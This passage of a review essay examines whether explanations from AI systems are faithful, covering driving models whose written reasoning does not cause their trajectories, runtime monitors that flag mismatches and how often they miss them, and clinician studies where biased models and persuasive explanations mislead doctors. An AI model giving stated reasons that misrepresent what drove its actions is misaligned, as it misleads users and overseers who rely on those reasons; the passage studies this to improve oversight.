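Consistency is a property of the output alone. Let $R(u,v)$ be 1 if a later stage $v$ fits an earlier stage $u$, and 0 if it doesn't. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs and multiply the results:

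$$F = R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a).$$

If the reasoning is faithful, the model derives each stage from the one before. Each stage then fits its predecessor, so with a judge that makes no mistakes, the first four factors are 1. The justification affects the trajectory only through the decision, so the trajectory must also fit the justification, and the last factor is 1 too. A single inconsistency found by such a judge therefore shows that the reasoning is unfaithful.

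A model could pass all five checks without using its stated decision to produce its trajectory. It could compute the trajectory directly from the images and separately write sentences that describe it well. Changing the decision would then leave the trajectory unchanged.

The proof also assumes that the model interprets words as people do. Otherwise, deriving one stage from another doesn't guarantee a good fit. A model that always steered right after writing "left" would depend completely on its text and still fail the check. Foutter and colleagues' definition is strict in another way, since the word "yield" alone doesn't specify where the road goes. The Alpamayo models, for example, also use the images to compute the trajectory.

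ORION's stated reasoning was consistent with its driving but not faithful to what caused it. Of the three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, ORION generally acted most consistently with its stated plan. At low speeds, the car's motion matched 96.5% of its statements that it would accelerate. The researchers then took a reason that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of another drive, which shortened the planned distance over three seconds by an average of 0.437 m. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m, and a string consisting only of the word "depicts" by 0.846 m. A prepared instruction to accelerate made the car brake. ORION's text therefore affected its driving, but not through its meaning, and a passenger could not have detected this by comparing the text with the car's movements.

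### What training for consistency gained

Inconsistent reasoning cannot be faithful, so rewarding consistency should remove at least some unfaithful reasoning. Foutter and colleagues trained a small VLM, Pinocchio, to judge each of the five links, and used its judgments as a reward while training a driving model. In an earlier comparison of 200 Alpamayo outputs, reinforcement learning that rewarded only accurate trajectories often improved the trajectory even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

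These results come from about 20,000 scenes on German roads, after training on American ones:

| Training | Trajectory error | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning, judged by a VLM | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward for accurate trajectories and Pinocchio's verdicts | 4.32 | 61.4% |

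Compared with rewarding accurate trajectories alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points but also increased trajectory error by about 4%. Its advantage over the other judge came from the links between reasoning and trajectory. The other judge did better on describing the scene correctly, scoring 76.9% against Pinocchio's 69.2%.

Gemini, Google's VLM, labelled the examples that Pinocchio learned from and also judged the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. Those biases probably don't account for all of the gain, because Gemini agreed with the majority of four people on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the link.

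The researchers expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations, so they used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 ordinary scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both its reasoning and its trajectory in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of about two scenes could easily be chance.

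Counted separately, the Pinocchio model's trajectory responded to the hazard in 21 of the 66 scenes and its reasoning in 12. For the model trained only for accurate trajectories, the trajectory responded in 16. Even after training for consistency, the trajectory often responded to a hazard that the reasoning did not give as the cause.

### Reasons taken from a rule-based planner

Another approach is to change the text a model learns from. People or other models usually write the reasons in driving datasets after the event, so even the training examples may give the wrong cause. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the reasons from conventional planning software, which follows explicit rules about gaps, speeds and safe lane changes. It records which rules and options led to each trajectory, turns these records into text, and trains a 4-billion-parameter VLM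 on the text and trajectory together.

In simulation with three cameras, the average trajectory error over three seconds was 0.47 without reasoning, 0.28 with short reasoning and 0.26 with detailed reasoning. The reference trajectories also came from the planners, so a lower error means closer imitation of a planner, not necessarily better driving on real roads.

The paper argues that such reasoning is tied to the motion by construction. That is true of the planner, whose rules selected the trajectory, but the VLM could learn to imitate the planner's text and its trajectories separately. Only tests like the edits above, applied to the trained VLM, would show whether its written reasoning affects the trajectory it produces.

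### Checking the reasons while the car drives

Retraining isn't always possible, so Yu and colleagues propose a monitor that raises an alarm when a planned trajectory doesn't match the stated reason. They tested several versions on the 100 sound reasons, 26 of which the trajectory did not carry out. The simplest version looks up set phrases, while the others ask an AI model to judge from the car's raw positions, either alone or with the car's distance from the lane centre.

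| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set phrases | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, raw positions | 18 | 15 | not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with lane | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Jev 1.14, with lane | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The lane information removed most of Opus's false alarms, which fits the doubts about measuring "left" from the car. Speed is a harder problem because Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. The set-phrase monitor is easily fast enough, but it missed 17 of the 26 mismatches. Of the AI judges the researchers timed, only Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, came close to keeping up, and it raised a false alarm on 22 of the 74 good plans.

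Mismatched trajectories were unsafe more often than matched ones (7 of 26, compared with 2 of 74). Every judge with lane information caught all seven. However, the monitor depends on the reason itself being sound, and in this study people had checked that in advance. Among all 150 pairs, 17 trajectories were unsafe, and 8 of those came with reasons the researchers had excluded. Reasons for changing lanes were especially poor, and only 16 of 42 passed the check. A monitor in a real car would also need to screen the reasons, because a trajectory that faithfully carried out a bad reason would raise no alarm.

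### Adjusting how much the trajectory follows the text

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, leave Alpamayo-1.5 and its text unchanged and alter the text's influence. The model builds its trajectory in a series of small steps. At each step their software calculates two updates, $v_{\text{with}}$ using the written reason and $v_{\text{without}}$ ignoring it, and combines them:

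$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}}).$$

A weight $w$ of 1 gives the original model, 0 removes the text's influence, and values above 1 increase it. Small networks choose $w$ at each step. To train them, the researchers tried every available weight on training scenes, completed the trajectory and compared it with the recorded drive.

In 300 simulated drives, the original model completed 252 without leaving the road or causing a collision. Ignoring the text reduced this to 243, a fixed weight of 0.5 raised it to 254, and the adjustable weight raised it to 262. The adjustable weight also reduced collisions that were the car's fault from 13 to 7. These differences are modest and come from one run per scene, but they suggest that the text helped in some scenes and hurt in others.

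Adjusting the weight given to the stated reason may make the car safer without making its explanations more faithful. The passenger still sees the same text, however closely the trajectory follows it. Showing the weight beside the reason would at least reveal how much influence the software gave the text, but testing whether the reason's meaning affected the trajectory would still require editing it.

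## Studies of users, deployed systems and legal requirements

### Clinicians given a biased model

An unreliable explanation does less damage if the reader notices the problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians notice such problems. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

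They judged two cases alone and six with ratings from an AI model. Three of the six ratings came from an ordinary model. The other three came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

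| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps showed the AI's bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. In one example, the highlighted areas were clearly outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To benefit from the heatmap, they had to realise that a highlighted collarbone was a reason to reject the AI's advice.

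With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with heatmaps to argue that explanations can be counterproductive. The figure is doubtful support for that claim because the fall was larger without heatmaps.

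Heatmaps may add little to good AI predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

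### Written reasons for a diagnosis

Written reasons seem to be more persuasive than heatmaps. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, who were trained to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, to judge 80 chest X-rays each. A VLM suggested one finding for each X-ray, and 70% of its suggestions were right. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap as well, 20 with a written reason and 20 with both. The researchers told them that each of these four kinds of output came from a different model, although the same classifier made all the suggestions.

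Averaged over all the films, the format made no significant difference. When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with written reasons alone than with both kinds of explanation, and 6.2 points less accurate than with heatmaps alone. They still liked the written reasons best, and thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. Doctors' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which explanation is safe. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who gave their highest ratings to a box drawn on the image together with a written report. Across all formats tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

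Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how medically correct each explanation was. Explanations helped when right suggestions came with sound explanations and wrong ones with visibly poor ones. In such cases, a heatmap and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. But a wrong suggestion can also come with fairly sound written reasons, for example when the text correctly describes a shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. When the written reasons for a wrong suggestion were fairly sound, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than if they had seen no explanation.

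These ratings do not measure faithfulness. The VLM wrote its reason after choosing the label, so the reason cannot have influenced the choice.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the written explanations came from a different model altogether. A classifier predicted whether a photograph showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and GPT-4V, a VLM, wrote reasons for that prediction. The participants were 623 people without medical training, who judged 12 photographs each. The researchers selected the photographs so that the classifier was right on 10 of the 12. These are the changes in the participants' accuracy, in points:

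| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best average and also did the most damage when the classifier was wrong. The average depends on how often that happens. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of the photographs, the expected change is

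$$a \times \text{gain when right} \;-\; (1-a) \times \text{loss when wrong}.$$

Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation improved people's performance by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and reduced it by 6.5 when the classifier was wrong. It is therefore the better choice only if the classifier is right on more than about 58% of photographs. If an unfamiliar camera reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, people with written explanations would do about 4 points worse than people with no AI, assuming they trusted the classifier as much as before. They might trust it less as the errors accumulated, but only if they could recognise the errors.

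Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name skin diseases without a list of options. Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that experience made them resilient. However, without AI the doctors' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could fall only a little, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another would not change it. Better evidence for resilience is that 320 medical students, doing the same task, followed the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, the department of the study's lead author, describes the effect as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

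It may also matter whether doctors see the AI's diagnosis before making their own. With written explanations, the share of doctors who got a case right only when the AI did was 19 points higher among those who saw the AI's diagnosis first than among those who made their own first. Each group had about 19 doctors, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

An explanation can contain useful information even if its conclusion is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, some readers without medical training made a wrong initial judgement and then received a wrong prediction from the AI. Seeing the explanation for that prediction shifted their judgement towards the right answer.

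### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable trial of written reasoning. In the trial, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis alone.

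Part of this gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it didn't. The reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. However, a regression on all the cases that adjusted for correctness still favoured it.

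The paper's figures give little support to its claim that the gain came from radiologists using the reasoning to catch errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the plain diagnosis and 80.0% with the list of five. Reasoning made a larger difference when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was faulty. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of these diagnoses with reasoning and 81.2% without it. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, faulty reasoning should have made them more hesitant.

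Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time if the model's answer had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. They also accepted correct advice more often when it came with a citation (77% of the time, compared with 34% without one). Some of the difference may reflect the questions themselves, since the study compared answers that had support with answers that did not.

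### Reading an explanation without the image

A blind person who asks a phone what is in front of them cannot check the explanation against the picture, as a doctor can with an X-ray. *Believing without Seeing* proposes two scores to help people in this position. Software with access to the picture or the list of possible answers calculates both scores.

The first score, visual fidelity, measures whether the explanation describes the image correctly. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building, and a VLM answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

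The second, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation rules out the other answers. Software removes any mention of the possible answers from the explanation $E$ and estimates the probability that the remaining text supports each of them. If $a_0$ is the answer the VLM gave, the score is

$$\frac{P(E \text{ supports } a_0)}{\sum_j P(E \text{ supports } a_j)}.$$

In the paper's example, a VLM answered "noon" for a photograph taken in the afternoon, citing a clock and the shadows. Its explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98 and "afternoon" with 0.72, and hardly supported the other two options, so contrastiveness was about 0.57. Only half of the visual details in the explanation matched the photograph, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The product of the two scores is about 0.29, which is low enough to be a clear warning that the answer may be wrong.

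People then judged whether a VLM's answers were right without seeing the images. For each type of score, 30 people judged answers to 100 questions about everyday photographs. Adding the product of the two scores to the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 points and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points, compared with showing the explanation alone. These figures exclude cases where people said they were unsure. The effects were similar but smaller on VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs.

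People seem to have responded mainly to the number. Labelling it "AI confidence", without mentioning visual details or alternative answers, made little difference. When participants saw scores from different sources under the same label, the better-calibrated scores led to better decisions, and ECE accounted for about 60% of the variation. These results suggest that users would have little protection if the score stayed high in fog or darkness, as many confidence scores do.

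GPT-4o checked the visual details in the main experiments. Two smaller open models gave comparable results, so the method doesn't depend on one checker. But the checker would also receive any blurred or deliberately altered photograph, and the attacks on second models described earlier made those models much less reliable. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o's right answers to the VizWiz questions had a slightly lower average product score than its wrong ones, though the paper attributes this mainly to a marking scheme that rejected valid answers.

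### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

An explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them spot any of the model's errors. If an AI model is right 75% of the time and a person alone is right 60% of the time, an explanation that persuades the person to always follow the model raises their accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though they then accept all of its mistakes.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from a system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed, which meant that agreement did not indicate accuracy.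 People still followed the advice more when they saw agreement, and seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more, but did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice.

A heatmap and a written reason that both point to the right lung could mislead a doctor who treats them as independent evidence, because both may come from the same mistake by the same model. Qian's attack on photograph checkers, described earlier, exploited this by making the verdict, heatmap and text agree.

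Earlier research fits this pattern. Mishra and colleagues summarise one meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but showing explanations with the predictions improved it no further. In another, covering 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the medical literature, that almost every kind of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

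### From experiments to hospitals and roads

All of these experiments used prepared cases, so they show that explanations can lead clinicians to wrong decisions, but not how often this harms patients. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* is closer to practice. It examined SAIS, a system that rates surgeons' technique from video. The researchers trained it on operations at one hospital, ran it on data from two others, and measured how reliable its explanations were for different groups of surgeons.

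One research evaluation compared the reliability of explanations for two groups of surgeons, who operated on prostate glands of different sizes, using a score where 1 is perfect. At the hospital that supplied the training data, explanations were more reliable for one group (0.54) than for the other (0.47). Reliability was the same for both groups at a second hospital (0.63), and the gap was reversed at a third (0.58 and 0.63). A hospital therefore can't assume that explanations tested elsewhere will be equally reliable or fair on its own cases. The evaluation did not monitor a product in routine use.

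Incident reports could easily miss a misleading explanation. If a clinician followed one of Jabbour's biased models when treating a real patient, the medical record would show a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia, a mistake that doctors also make without AI. To trace the mistake to the model, an investigator would need to know what the model had advised and which version was running. To trace it to the heatmap, the investigator would also need a copy of the heatmap and an estimate of what the clinician would have decided without it. The experiments could make such an estimate only because they had comparison groups.

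US rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. A report depends on someone suspecting the device, and a doctor who found its explanation convincing has little reason to suspect it. A small number of reports would therefore be weak evidence that explanations are harmless.

It may be hard to establish whether a car's written explanation contributed to a crash. Even a wrong explanation may have had nothing to do with the crash, because the text sometimes has little influence on the car's trajectory. To check, an investigator would need to rerun the model with edited text, which requires the camera images and the exact version of the model.

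### What the rules require

Three articles of the EU's AI Act address these problems in high-risk systems, which in the Act as adopted in 2024 include many AI-based medical devices. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and, where applicable, to provide information that helps explain it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, and mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err.

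An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on their type. The Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle safety legislation.

None of the three articles explicitly calls for separate tests of whether a heatmap or confidence score stays reliable on degraded or altered images. A regulator might count a confidence score as part of the output and expect it to be robust, but a developer might argue that stable diagnoses are enough. A robustness test that looked only at answers could pass a system that is vulnerable to several of the attacks described earlier, which changed the heatmap or the confidence score but not the answer.

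The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical AI. When Jabbour's study appeared in 2023, the University of Michigan noted that FDA guidance asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. The study's results cast doubt on this safeguard, at least when clinicians review the logic by looking at heatmaps. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so adding an explanation to an X-ray model doesn't exempt it.

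Rules for automated driving focus on what the vehicle does. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the vehicle to record events such as the system being switched on or prompting the driver to take over. The regulation doesn't require the system to explain its manoeuvres, and it sets no tests for such explanations. The US road safety agency requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and their circumstances, but these reports don't test the model's written reasoning.

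### Whether safety should depend on explanations

The best argument for imperfect explanations is that they help developers find faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Examining how it worked revealed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. The prediction may have been accurate at that hospital, so testing on more patients there might not have exposed the problem. But the model could fail if the pattern of religious visits changed, and the explanation let people see this in advance.

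Explanations also matter to people who want to contest a decision, because it is hard to challenge a refusal without knowing the grounds for it. This is a reason to require explanations and to require that they be faithful. An explanation like the one in Slack and colleagues' lending example, which named income instead of race, would lead people to appeal on the wrong grounds.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that verification is a more reliable way to achieve safe deployment than explanation. Outcome tests measure what patients and passengers care about, without requiring anyone to interpret a heatmap. For instance, a breakdown of results by age would have exposed the model that diagnosed pneumonia in people over 80. But tests cover only the hospitals, roads and groups of people included in them, and someone has to think of checking age.

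The two approaches work well together during development. The COVID-19 marker-swap study, for example, also used heatmaps to examine what the models relied on. A doctor at work has neither the time nor the tools for such checks. Participants in the study by Kayser and colleagues averaged 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds with both a heatmap and a written explanation.
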